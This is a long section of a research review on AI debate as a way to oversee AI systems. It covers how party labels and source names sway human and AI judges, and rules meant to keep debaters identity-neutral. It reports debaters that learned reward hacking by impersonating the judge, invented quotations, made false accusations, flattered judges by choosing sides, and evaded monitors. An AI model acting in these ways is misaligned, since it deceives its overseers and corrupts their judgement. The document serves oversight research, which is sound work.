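In October 2026 a second team, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), reported results from 507 human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The study used ten scientific topics, such as nuclear fusion and quantum computers. Roughly half the judges began with a false general belief about their topic, for example that nobody had ever built a working quantum computer. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued over a more specific pair of statements, in three turns of about 100 words each. Each person took part in only one of five conditions, including debate, consultancy and group discussion.

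Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028), while consultancy barely changed it (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The evidence that debate helped is stronger than the evidence that it beat consultancy. The percentages correspond to about 92 judges in the debate condition and 80 in consultancy, so the nine-point difference in final accuracy has a margin of error of about 15 points. The debate group also started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its gain may be a recovery from an unlucky start.

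AI judges gave mixed results across more than 75,000 decisions. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance, and the accuracy of Gemma 3, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, its accuracy started at 13.1% and debate lowered it to 8.1%. A developer who replaces human judges with a model, as Irving and colleagues suggested, can't assume that debate will correct the model's mistakes.

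Combining human judges' verdicts, with more weight for confident judges, raised group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Voting produced no significant gain for AI panels, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. When most members of a panel of identical models held the same false belief, voting preserved the error, much as it would preserve a bias from party loyalty that most human judges shared.

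The researchers left out politically polarised topics because these often have no agreed answer to measure accuracy against. They chose subjects on which people have weak beliefs, and they didn't tell the debaters what the judges believed. Their results suggest that debate can correct judges' mistakes about quantum computers, but judges have much less reason to defend those mistakes than to defend their party.

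### Debates about values and politics

A year earlier, part of the same team had tested debate on 145 questions without an answer key, most of them moral dilemmas. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) first recorded which answer each of four models preferred. They then told the model about a judge likely to prefer the opposite answer and let it choose which side to defend. The models often switched to the side the judge was likely to prefer, but rarely switched when they had no description of the judge.

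A debater can therefore flatter a judge before writing any argument, by choosing the side the judge favors. Here the other debater automatically took the opposite side. In the original 2018 game, both debaters choose their own answers, so both might adopt the judge's prejudice and leave nobody to challenge it.

The experiment can't show whether flattery works, because the real judge was a different AI model told to be objective. That judge also gave the same verdict in about 85% of repeated debates on a question, whichever models were arguing, so its own opinion probably mattered more than anything the debaters wrote.

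Other researchers gave the debaters political identities. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, had AI agents argue about 131 personal dilemmas while playing characters who differed in age, gender, country, class, ideology and personality. Ideology and personality affected the outcomes most. But the debates had no separate judge and ended when the two agents agreed or ran out of turns. A character's ideology also changed what it argued and how readily it gave way, so the results don't show how a speaker's identity affects a listener.

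Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) came closer in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, where simulated left-wing and right-wing users defended the same positions to a language model. The model accepted the left-wing users' arguments 13.6 percentage points more often than the right-wing users'. But each user gave reasons typical of their politics. A left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user because the state is overreaching. The difference could have come from the reasons rather than from who gave them.

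The preference also depended on training data. One small model favoured left-wing users by 13.1 points after extra training on Wikipedia articles, but favoured right-wing users by 1.2 points after training on matching articles from Grokipedia. Developers could therefore unintentionally change which debater an AI judge favours by changing its training data.

### Tactics that grow in training

No published experiment seems to have tracked whether training makes debaters use party cues more often on political questions, but experiments on other tasks show that an irrelevant tactic can spread quickly.

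Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model to solve maths problems, using a weaker AI judge's verdicts as the reward. In a version without an opponent, the model learned to insert comments impersonating the judge, such as announcements that the judge was convinced. About 90% of its answers did this by the time training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. This resembles a false identity claim because it relies on a source's authority instead of improving the argument.

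When a critic also argued against each solution, the solver did not develop this habit, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer. That is encouraging for debate, but the critic learned its own tricks. Without a word limit, it won almost every round by writing very long arguments. Against a judge that the researchers had weakened further, it invented quotations and made bold false accusations in capital letters. Instructing the critic to confirm correct solutions made no difference by the end of training, because it earned more reward by attacking them.

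Kenton and colleagues warn that results may differ for value questions, since a judge may find it harder to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one. Political parties were also irrelevant to the maths problems.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models on political text. Two small models wrote pairs of campaign statements for congressional candidates, 20 simulated voters chose between them, and the models learned from the winners. Under the simpler of two training methods, the share of statements with populist language rose from 26.7% to 30.0% for one model and from 23.0% to 24.5% for the other. In one example, the statement written before training called the candidate a "defender of our Constitution", and the one written after training described the candidate as resisting "the radical progressive left's assault" on it. The new version ties the opposition to an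 out-group, much as a debater might tie AI licences to Bernie Sanders.

These increases are small, and so were the gains in votes, with the trained models beating their earlier versions in 52% to 54% of contests. The voters were simulated, and no opponent could reply to the statements. Still, nobody had asked the models to attack progressives, and they had instructions to stay truthful.

Another experiment improved the debaters' instructions instead of the model itself. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) gives an example in which competing prompts earned chess-style ratings based on how often they won over an AI judge. A prompt to claim falsely that everyone supports something scored 479, while a prompt to invent data scored 332. By the fifth generation, a longer prompt about the debater's "unparalleled expertise" had reached 567. The judge couldn't see the passage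 that the questions were about, so claims about the speaker or popular support were among the few things it could use to decide.

### Swapping only the party label

If verdicts change when researchers swap only the party labels, identity appeals win debates. For example, researchers could make two versions of a finished debate about the Hawley–Blumenthal licensing framework. The debater in favour would say in one version that a Republican senator helped write the framework, and in the other that a Democratic senator did. Both statements are true, and the versions would differ by one word.

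Suppose Republican and Democratic judges read the two versions, with these made-up results for how often the debater in favour wins:

| Judges | Speech mentions the Republican | Speech mentions the Democrat | Advantage of the Republican label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 56% | 48% | +8 points |
| Democrats | 50% | 54% | −4 points |

By the same calculation as in the messenger experiments, the effect of sharing the judge's party is

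*g* = (8 − (−4)) / 2 = 6 points.

The extra persuasiveness of a Republican who supports regulation, *u*, is two points.

Because an endorsement can be reasonable evidence, the researchers should tell every judge beforehand that the framework has one author from each party. The label in the speech would then add no information, and any remaining effect would come from reminding judges of their own side. The researchers should also vary the speaking order, since Carro and colleagues (2025) found that their AI judge favoured whichever debater spoke second.

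If each judge gives one verdict, an 80% chance of detecting a six-point effect requires about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.06² ≈ 545

judges for each combination of party and label, or roughly 2,200 in total. That is over four times as many people as in the October 2026 study.

To find out whether training favours party cues, researchers would need to save debates from the beginning and end of training, count the cues in each set, and run the swap on both. The count alone could mislead, because a cue might spread just by appearing alongside arguments that win for other reasons.

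## Tests of how source labels sway AI judges

In debate training, AI judges would replace human judges in most rounds. If an AI judge scores an argument higher because of the name attached to it, debaters will learn to attach that name, whether or not a human judge would be swayed by it.

A model trained to imitate human judges may inherit their party loyalties, but a general-purpose model told to act as judge belongs to no party, so developers might hope it would judge only the argument. Researchers have tested this mostly by showing models the same text attributed to different sources.

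### One argument under two letterheads

The preregistered study *The Argument and the Letterhead* showed each text under more than one name to isolate the effect of the speaker's name, as Loi (2026) explains in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*. Its six fixed texts were two opposing arguments each on American AI policy, Swiss nuclear energy and the "debt brake", Germany's constitutional limit on borrowing. The names usually came in pairs that readers would expect to disagree. Five chat models and a specialised evaluator called Jev produced 2,976 usable ratings, each in a separate request so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

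The clearest result came from OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. Loi credited two arguments about American AI policy either to CODEPINK, an anti-war organisation, or to College Republicans, a student group. The table shows the average ratings, with differences calculated before rounding.

| Argument | CODEPINK | College Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 | −0.281 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 | +0.021 |

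A fixed preference for one source cannot produce this pattern. If each rating were the sum of the text's quality and the model's preference for the source, subtracting one source's rating from the other's would cancel the quality, and the difference would be the same for every text. Here the two differences are 0.30 apart, so the effect of the name must depend on the argument. A scale that compressed high scores could also shrink a gap, but that is unlikely here because it would have to erase a gap of 0.28 among scores barely above 0.64, with about a quarter of the scale still unused.

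Loi's preferred explanation is that the argument fit one source better than the other. One might expect a Republican group, but not an anti-war group, to argue from national security. Sol's written evaluation included doubts about whether CODEPINK had really made the argument, and those doubts seem to have lowered the score for the argument itself. In the experiments with human readers, by contrast, unexpected speakers tended to gain credibility. Loi's study didn't test the argument without a name attached, so it can't show whether CODEPINK's name lowered the rating or the Republicans' name raised it.

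Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each showed a difference between gaps of more than 0.05 on at least one German and one Swiss comparison. GPT-4o and Jev stayed below that level on every pair tested. Names could still affect their scores, because a judge that took 0.2 off everything from CODEPINK would also show no difference between the gaps. Fit does not explain all the results, since Sonnet 4.5 responded differently to two German groups that Loi had placed on the same side of the debt-brake debate.

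An earlier exploratory audit by Loi suggests that an unexpected source can raise or lower an argument's rating. When an argument for loosening the debt brake carried the name of Christian Lindner, a former finance minister known for fiscal conservatism, Claude Sonnet 4 raised its rating from 0.65 to 0.75. Its stated reason was that economic conditions must be severe to change his mind. When an argument for keeping the brake carried the name of a Social Democratic leader, the rating fell from 0.65 to 0.60 because the position seemed out of character. Loi collected the ratings one after another in the same conversation, so some of these changes may reflect comparison with earlier answers. The rating never changed in eight of the 26 conversations.

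With a judge like Sol, a debater might do best to credit each argument to the source that would be expected to make it. Josh Hawley's support for AI licensing should impress a Republican voter, partly because it is unexpected, but with such a judge it might help the debater less than a consumer group's endorsement.

### A nationality label

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, found that the effect of nationality labels similarly depended on content. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) wrote 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, including no source, a person from a named country, and a named AI model, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

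When the statements had no source, the models' average agreement was above 90%. Crediting them to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. On international politics, DeepSeek's agreement fell by 24 percentage points, Grok 2's by 14 and o3-mini's by three, while Mistral's fall of 4.5 points was not statistically significant. DeepSeek's agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when it was credited to "a person" and 0% when it was credited to a person from China. Its stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to hold the Chinese government's position.

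The Chinese label lowered DeepSeek's agreement by 23 points on the war in Ukraine but raised it by about one point on the war in Gaza. A fixed dislike of Chinese authors doesn't fit these results, for the same reason that a fixed liking doesn't fit Loi's. The four models are now old, and a nationality is not a party, but the Taiwan example resembles Sol's treatment of CODEPINK.

### Labels that explanations leave out

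A developer might hope to catch this behaviour by reading the judge's explanations. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, February 2026) describes a test of six models that chose the better of two answers and gave a reason. The test used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts. The researchers attached a label to each answer, then swapped the labels without changing the answers.

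The judges preferred answers labelled as coming from an expert, then a human, then a language model, and last an unknown source. Their explanations mentioned these labels in at most about 2% of cases. Dates had larger effects. Swapping the labels "1950" and "2025" on creative texts shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 percentage points, and none of its explanations mentioned the date.

Labels swayed even models that often mentioned them. On factual questions, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 mentioned the date in 46% and 57% of their explanations, yet their choices shifted by 37 and 32 points. Some of these shifts may be sensible, because a scientific explanation from 2025 is probably better than one from 1950, and an expert's answer is probably better than a stranger's. The bigger problem for debate is that an AI judge's explanation can discuss only the merits even when a label changed the verdict, as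 happened in the editorials that Cohen's students wrote about welfare.

### When the label says "your own"

An AI judge belongs to no party, but it may still favour work labelled as its own. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (August 2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues tested ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model repeatedly chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 prewritten sentences, and all ten then rated the selections on seven-point scales. Because the models wrote no prose, the judges could not recognise any model's style.

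Without labels, the judges did not reliably favour their own selections once the researchers accounted for quality and for how strict each judge was. The researchers then paired selections that a judge had rated about equally and described each as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The average score was about 4.9 with the "own" label and 4.5 with the other, regardless of which model had made the selection. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. The gap is about 7% of the scale, somewhat more than the 4% effect of a party source on Americans' views of solar geoengineering.

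This suggests an identity appeal that no human judge would respond to. A debater could write "as a fellow Claude model", which might be true. But in this experiment the researchers supplied the label in their prompt, and a judge might give less weight to a debater's own claim.

The effect also varies between judges. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), telling a model that it had written an answer raised the model's reliability rating of that answer by only about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale. The study distinguishes rating an answer from correcting it, so a higher rating may not change how the judge handles an error. Germani and Spitale found that three of four models agreed slightly less with statements they were told they had written. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), an Anthropic judge gave higher scores to texts whose file names credited a rival company's model, while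 a Google judge gave lower ones. A single adjustment therefore can't remove the effect from every judge.

### Judges with political profiles

Developers may give AI judges political profiles so that the judges represent a divided public. The profiled judges in the COVID-19 debates matched their human counterparts poorly, but a profile can still make a judge respond to source names.

Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, ran the closest AI equivalent of a party-cue experiment. They collected 1,075 posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties: Pedro Sánchez on the centre-left, Alberto Núñez Feijóo on the centre-right and Santiago Abascal on the radical right. After removing the leaders' and parties' names, they had one open model, gpt-oss-20b, read the posts while playing 791 different characters. Each character had a biography and a set of values but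 no stated ideology. Each saw four versions of every post it judged, one with no author and one under each leader's name.

On a scale from −1 to +1, the names of Sánchez and Feijóo each lowered support by 0.10, and Abascal's by 0.19. Characters who placed themselves on the left penalised Sánchez least, and those on the right penalised Feijóo least. Except on corruption, the name of the leader closest to a character generally made little or no difference. Leaders' names therefore drove support away more than they attracted it, as Nicholson found with American voters in 2008.

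Some of the penalty may come from implausible attributions. At least 46% of the posts didn't suit one or more of the leaders. For example, a post speaking for the government appeared under an opposition leader's name. The model's picture of Spanish politics was also out of date. Its characters ranked the leaders in the same order as the average of 48 monthly opinion surveys, but they matched surveys from before the model's knowledge ended in June 2024 more closely than later ones. An AI judge might likewise rely on where the American parties stood on AI some years ago.

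Loaded language can also divide judges with political profiles. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) had six small open models rate, on a five-point scale, how likely they were to endorse tweets about the war in Ukraine. When the models played left-leaning and right-leaning characters, the two groups' ratings differed by 1.02 points on tweets that used slogans, name-calling, loaded words or appeals to fear, and by 0.08 on tweets that used none of these. When they played a typical user with no stated politics, they rated tweets with these techniques 0.81 points lower than tweets without them. The two sets of tweets probably also differed in what they argued, so the wording may not fully explain these differences. On news articles, the gap between the characters grew less, from 0.24 points without these techniques to 0.52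 with them.

Models without a profile do not behave like human partisans. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* reran four experiments, originally involving 8,558 people, on ten models with no assigned party. The researchers compared how models and people ranked the experimental conditions, using a measure that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Scores ranged from −0.26 to 0.31 for the study of party polarisation by Druckman and colleagues, and from −0.02 to 0.22 for Mullinix's study of party endorsements. The highest score in any of the four experiments was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini on an energy law.

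This does not show that the models are immune to party cues, since they could respond to an endorsement in ways that people don't. The models also have no party, so it is unsurprising that they don't follow party leaders. Models often declined to give an opinion, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so often enough that the researchers had to drop it from all four comparisons. Debaters can't learn from a judge that won't take sides on a political question.

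### Whether a judge should ignore sources

A developer could respond by telling the judge to ignore who is speaking. Loi argues that this policy is itself contestable and shouldn't be treated as a neutral default. It suits a mathematical proof, because a reader can check each step and learns nothing more from the author's name. But many claims can't be checked this way, and then it matters who makes them and what the speaker stands to lose. A tobacco executive who admits that smoking is dangerous provides evidence that a campaigner saying the same thing does not, and a judge that ignores all sources loses that evidence.

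At the end of one of Loi's audit conversations, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that an argument's strength should not depend on who makes it, but at the end of another it stressed the importance of considering the source. It never explained when each principle should apply.

Loi calls the blanket rule "Platonic" because it assumes that designers already know the correct way to reason. Loi's "Liberal" alternative is a set of procedures that people who want to reason together could not reasonably reject. The judge should separately assess the quality of the argument, the credibility of the source and whether the source really said it. Doubts about whether CODEPINK wrote a text, for example, would not count against the reasoning in it. The judge should ignore the source for any part of an argument that can be checked directly, and consider the source only where the argument relies on testimony.

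Under these norms, a judge would give extra weight to a speaker who departs from an expected position only if the speaker really made the statement, making it had real negative consequences for them, and the judge knows enough of the context to see why those consequences make the speaker more reliable. The judge should base the expected position on the speaker's public record rather than on stereotypes. Loi does not want to fix the weights in advance, because the consequences of dissent differ so much between groups, and accepts that two judges following the same norms may reach different verdicts.

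In a debate, however, the debater chooses the source. Bob Inglis, the Republican who lost his seat after calling for action on climate change, meets all of Loi's conditions. He made the statement, it harmed his career, and the circumstances are well known. But a debater could search hundreds of Republican politicians for someone like him, and the earlier example with ten party figures showed that an endorsement found this way can be very weak evidence. Loi's conditions concern the speaker, but the judge also needs to ask how likely the debater was to find such a speaker if the policy were bad. If the debater was almost certain to find one, the judge loses almost nothing by ignoring the endorsement, and the rule that Loi rejects in general is nearly right for this case.

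Loi partly anticipates this objection, noting that an apparently self-sacrificing statement can be a tactic, as when a salesperson admits a small weakness to seem honest. Loi also calls for judgments that clever framing can't shift. But the judge must still work out from context how much each endorsement is worth. A debater in training would see the judge do this thousands of times and could learn which endorsements the judge overvalues.

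The objection is weaker for facts that nobody in the debate can check, such as what inspectors found inside an AI company. The judge then has to rely on someone's word, and hiding the source would leave her unable to tell an inspector from the company's spokesperson. It is doubtful that current models can weigh such sources well. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, 2026) found that 13 open models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but that repeating the less credible source could reverse the preference. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), sources that cited impossible statistics influenced models nearly as much as sources that cited valid ones in two of three subject areas. A debater could exploit either weakness to win over a judge with an untrustworthy source.

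### Fewer human loyalties, other weaknesses

The best evidence for replacing human judges with AI comes from a comparison of how the two rate fallacious comments. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, showed 505 Americans comments on the news and told them that a human, an AI or a combination of the two had written them. On a five-point scale, people rated the logic of fallacious comments at 3.35 when the label said "human" and 2.53 when it said "AI". GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave much the same ratings whatever the label.

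These judges were therefore better than people at ignoring an irrelevant label. But a reader can find a fallacy by inspecting the text, and the researchers chose politically neutral subjects. Loi's texts, like most policy debates, were political arguments with no correct score, and the name attached to a text sometimes changed its score a lot.

More capable judges should help with some weaknesses. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that a very small model changed 32% of its verdicts when two answers swapped places, while much stronger ones changed 12% to 15%. Adding more judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because models tend to make the same mistakes. If each judge is right 80% of the time, then by the study's formula a majority of three would be right 89.6% of the time with independent errors, but only 81.6% of the time with a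 correlation of 0.5 between their errors.

Replacing human judges with AI ones therefore changes the problem more than it removes it. A model without a political profile may show no loyalty to a senator's party, but it may mark down an argument that seems out of character for its source, or favour work it is told is its own. Giving the model a political profile to make it more representative can bring party loyalty back. A debater that learns to exploit these biases may also learn to argue in ways that are useless or off-putting to the people who eventually read its arguments.

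AI judges are easier to test than human ones because a developer can rerun the same debate with the names removed or swapped as often as necessary, while a person who has read one version can't judge the other afresh. Yeste and colleagues collected four verdicts on each of 322,470 pairings of a character and a post, far more than any human experiment could.

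## Rules that would bar debaters from signalling identity

A developer who can strip the names from a finished debate could also stop debaters from using them. An identity-neutral persona rule would forbid debaters from claiming, implying or signalling through style a political or social identity. In a recent study of unfamiliar science, by contrast, Carro and colleagues told debaters to use "both logical reasoning and persuasive rhetoric" and to treat winning as the primary objective.

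A developer could write such a rule in at least five ways. The table shows what each would do to the five identity appeals from the licensing debate.

| Rule | Real endorsement | Invented endorsement | Claimed identity | Coded language | Tying the opponent to the out-group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No claims of personal identity | Allows | Allows | Blocks | Allows | Allows |
| No naming of parties or politicians | Blocks most | Blocks most | Blocks some | Allows | Blocks most |
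| Endorsements only in a checked record | Moves to the record | Blocks | Allows | Allows | Blocks some |
| A separate model rewrites both cases neutrally | Allows | Allows | Blocks most | Blocks most | Softens |
| A monitor penalises breaches | Deters | Deters, if the monitor can check it | Deters | Deters, if the monitor recognises it | Deters |

### What each rule costs

The ban on personal identity claims is the easiest to enforce, because any such claim from a language model is false. For the same reason, the ban withholds no true information from the judge. A text search for phrases such as "as a lifelong" or "those of us who" would find many breaches. A second model could look for invented experiences, since many of the AI comments on Reddit included these without naming an identity. But the ban doesn't restrict what the debater says about other people's identities.

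The ban on parties and politicians is also easy to check, using a list of names, but debaters can get round it with descriptions. An informed judge who reads "a senator from Missouri" will still think of Josh Hawley, and a debater can say "as a conservative" without naming a party. This ban also removes more, because a debater could no longer point out that Hawley's plan would give the decision to Donald Trump's Energy Department, although it matters who issues the licences. An exception for officials who would run the policy would let debaters state that fact, but it would also let them mention Trump whenever his name helped them.

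Under the third rule, debaters leave endorsements out of their speeches, and the judge gets a separate list of who supports and who opposes the proposal. A person or model checks each entry against a dated source and notes which bill it concerned. Any endorsement in a speech then breaks the rule, even if it is true. The judge no longer hears the debater explain why an endorsement matters, for example because the endorser helped write the provisions. Whoever compiles the list also decides whose opinion counts, and a Republican judge can still look through it for Republicans.

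Rewriting both cases is the only one of the five rules that acts directly on style. Debaters can write what they want, but someone has to check the rewriter's work for lost or altered claims. Each debater could be allowed to reject a rewrite that changes its argument. The choice of arguments would still hint at a party, since a case built on national security sounds more Republican than one built on workers' rights. Careless rewriting could also remove a precise term because one party uses it more.

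A monitor is a model that reads every speech and takes away points for breaches. It can enforce any of the other rules or a general ban on signalling identity. Debaters can still use signals that it fails to recognise. Its false alarms also deprive the judge of information, because a debater that loses points for "climate change" will stop using the term.

### One speech under all five rules

Here is a made-up speech for the licence, aimed at a Republican judge. The party platform and the claim about donors are inventions.

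> As a lifelong conservative, I distrust regulators. But Josh Hawley wants to make developers get permission before release, and our state party's platform calls for licensing. The Democrats' donors in Big Tech want no tests at all. Silicon Valley elites shouldn't experiment on American families. A test before release catches dangers while they're still easy to fix.

| Rule applied alone | What happens to the speech |
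|---|---|
| No claims of personal identity | The opening becomes "Regulators make mistakes", and "our state party" becomes "the state party" |
| No naming of parties or politicians | The sentence about Hawley and the platform goes, and "the Democrats' donors in Big Tech" becomes "donors in Big Tech" |
| Checked record | The same sentence goes. A list shows that Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed licensing in 2023, that Bernie Sanders backs permits and that Trump opposes slowing AI down. It has no entry for the state platform |
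| Neutral rewrite | The line about elites becomes "Companies should not release untested models to the public". Hawley's name stays |
| Monitor | The words stay, but the debater loses points for each breach the monitor finds. It is most likely to miss "elites" |

With all five rules in force, the judge would get the list and this speech:

> Regulators make mistakes, but companies should not release untested models to the public. A test before release catches dangers while they are still easy to fix.

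The speech has shrunk from 59 words to 26, which leaves the debater room to explain how the test would work.

The rules would remove more substance from the opposing case. Without them, its debater might write that permits are a project of Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and that Hawley's version would let Trump's Energy Department decide who may sell a model. With them, the debater could write only that one current proposal would let a federal department decide who may sell a model, so the judge would learn how the plan works but not who runs the department.

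### Checking endorsements like quotations

Some debate experiments already check quotations automatically. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had models debate questions about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. A tool compared each quotation with the story and marked exact matches as verified, and the researchers told the judge to trust only those. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly after a debate and 60% when they saw only the question and the possible answers. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) uses the same marks, and *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes an earlier format that also limited how much a debater could quote.

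Checking quotations stopped debaters from passing off invented ones as verified, but not from choosing real ones selectively. In consultancy, a single adviser arguing for the wrong answer often picked passages that seemed to help and avoided the rest. In 74% of the mistaken verdicts after consultancy, the judge had failed to draw out the missing evidence. In debates, the opponent could have supplied that evidence, but 67% of mistaken verdicts happened partly because the debater with the right answer used evidence poorly. A record that covers both sides from the start would not depend on the opponent's skill.

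Khan and colleagues also found that AI judges sometimes believed quotations marked as unverified. A warning label may therefore not be enough, and a record of endorsements should leave out anything the checker can't confirm.

These experiments had a fixed text, so a program could check whether a sentence appeared in the story. Endorsements have no such text, and it takes more judgement to decide whether Hawley's support for a 2023 framework carries over to a different bill in 2026.

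### How well models keep to a persona

Evidence on whether models keep to an assigned persona comes mostly from role-play. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds. The models gradually lost the character's knowledge and style and stepped out of the role more often. This happened faster when users asked for practical help than when they interviewed the character. The conversations fitted easily within the models' memory limits, so the instructions were still available to them. Their answers became more like those of the same model with no persona.

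If a debater told to be neutral drifts back to its default behaviour, it may do little harm, because by default these models speak as AI assistants. Three-round debates also leave little time for drift. The larger risk is that training on verdicts changes the default itself. Luz de Araujo and colleagues did not train their models to win anything, so their results do not address this risk.

*Back in Style* (2026), a pilot study with simulated customers, suggests that keeping speeches short would make it harder for debaters to signal identity. Across five customer-service agents, personas were easier to tell apart when conversations were longer, with a correlation of 0.79. Five data points can produce a correlation that high by chance, but a real effect is plausible because each extra sentence gives a speaker another opportunity to use a revealing word.

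### What neutral rewriting leaves behind

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, tested how much political information survives when a model rewrites a text. They trained classifiers to predict the party of the people behind 710 texts from Congress, then applied them to versions that GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro had polished or rephrased. The classifiers' F1 score fell from 0.664 to 0.591, where random guessing would score 0.490. Rewriting therefore removed

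(0.664 − 0.591) / (0.664 − 0.490) ≈ 42%

of the classifiers' advantage over guessing, and more than half of it remained.

Rewriting debaters' arguments might work better or worse than this. The researchers asked those older models to improve the writing, and a current model told to hide the writer's party would probably remove more signs of it. But the classifiers were trained on the original texts, and one trained on rewritten texts might detect signals that these missed.

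After rewriting, the classifiers also mistook Republicans for Democrats more often than the reverse. A rewriter that had the same effect in a debate could make both debaters sound like Democrats to a Republican judge, who might then discount both of their arguments.

Rewriting a text with its author's style in mind can hide the author better than plain paraphrasing. In *I Am No One* (2026), a score for identifying authors fell from 66 to 37 after plain paraphrasing, and to 26 after a rewrite guided by the author's style. A stricter privacy method hid the author of one long post by reducing it to a single sentence, which lost most of its meaning. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) reports that plain paraphrasing keeps much of the sentence structure. Its method finds the features that identify an author and rewrites the text to avoid them, which brought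 identification close to chance in a targeted test. These methods hide one person, though, and a party's typical arguments may be harder to remove than one writer's habits.

An AI judge may also recognise the company behind a debater. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models single stories, news articles and opinion pieces with no list of possible authors. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The clues included punctuation, such as the spaces Claude puts around dashes. So removing the names "GPT" and "Grok" from a debate may not hide the debaters' makers from an AI judge. Passing both cases through the same rewriter might hide them, because both would take on its style. Desai and colleagues did not test debates, however.

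A monitor may also do worse on text unlike its training data. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025) compares classifiers of political leaning on 12 datasets, and every classifier did worse on datasets it had not been trained on. A developer would therefore need to train and test the monitor on debates, including debates about new issues.

### What even-handedness tests measure

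Anthropic trains Claude to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal, according to the company's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). This training goal comes close to an identity-neutral persona rule. The company's published test measures how a model treats opposing political sides, not whether its own leaning can be identified. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that request the same kind of help from each side. An AI grader checks whether the two answers are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge other views and whether the model refuses. On equal helpfulness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

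Some of these prompts ask for persuasive essays, so the test gives a rough idea of whether a model argues both sides equally well. This matters to a debate developer because a model that defends licences badly would put that side at a disadvantage in every round. But the test covers only single replies, mostly on American politics, and doesn't check whether readers can guess the writer's party. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* adds that GPT-5, used as an additional grader, sometimes passed a pair of answers when one was neutral but ignored the request. Grading debates this way would reward a debater who stayed neutral by failing to argue.

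OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics, each worded from five political angles. The grader looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully without a request to do so
- refusing to answer without good reason.

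The third is closest to claiming an identity. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models, and OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies showed any political bias. This estimate is weak evidence about debaters, because most ChatGPT conversations are not political and the model gains nothing by winning them.

### Disclosure duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act already requires providers to design AI systems so that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious (European Commission, *Article 50*). This duty took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) add that AI agents should also disclose on whose behalf they act.

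Disclosure undercuts false claims of identity, but the law does not cover political signals. A debater that has disclosed what it is can still quote Hawley or complain about elites. If a debater counts as an agent acting for a company, the disclosure could also give the judge a new cue, because companies have political reputations.

Much debate training would fall outside these duties. The guidelines exclude systems built and used only for scientific research, as well as exchanges between AI systems whose output is not meant to reach people. But anyone who published a debate to inform voters would have to label the text as AI-generated, unless a human editor had reviewed it and someone took editorial responsibility.

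According to Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content*, a law firm's summary, this labelling duty does not cover a chatbot reply seen only by the person who asked. A voluntary code on hidden watermarks also exempts texts under about 150 words, which would include many single debate speeches.

### Objections and replies

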